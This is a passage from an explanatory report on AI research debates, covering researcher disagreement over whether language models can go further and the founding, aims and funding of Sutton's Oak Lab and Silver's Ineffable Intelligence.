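Researchers at the leading laboratories disagree about how much is missing. The Decoder reports that some at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still go a long way. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind discussed the question publicly with LeCun. Tworek falls between the two camps, since he calls continuous learning one of the last missing pieces. These are the opinions of individuals, many of whom have a company or research programme at stake, and they are weak evidence of how common each view is.

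Sutton and Silver have both founded companies to pursue their ideas. Sutton started Oak Lab in Toronto with Javed. The lab aims to develop algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, according to The Indian Express. Its long-term goal is to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton and Javed say in the Sequoia Capital podcast that synthetic data is "a big mistake", because they think no simulator can match the complexity of the world.

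Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is in London and has much more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. It intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. These reports date from the first months of both companies and include no experimental results that could test either founder's argument.
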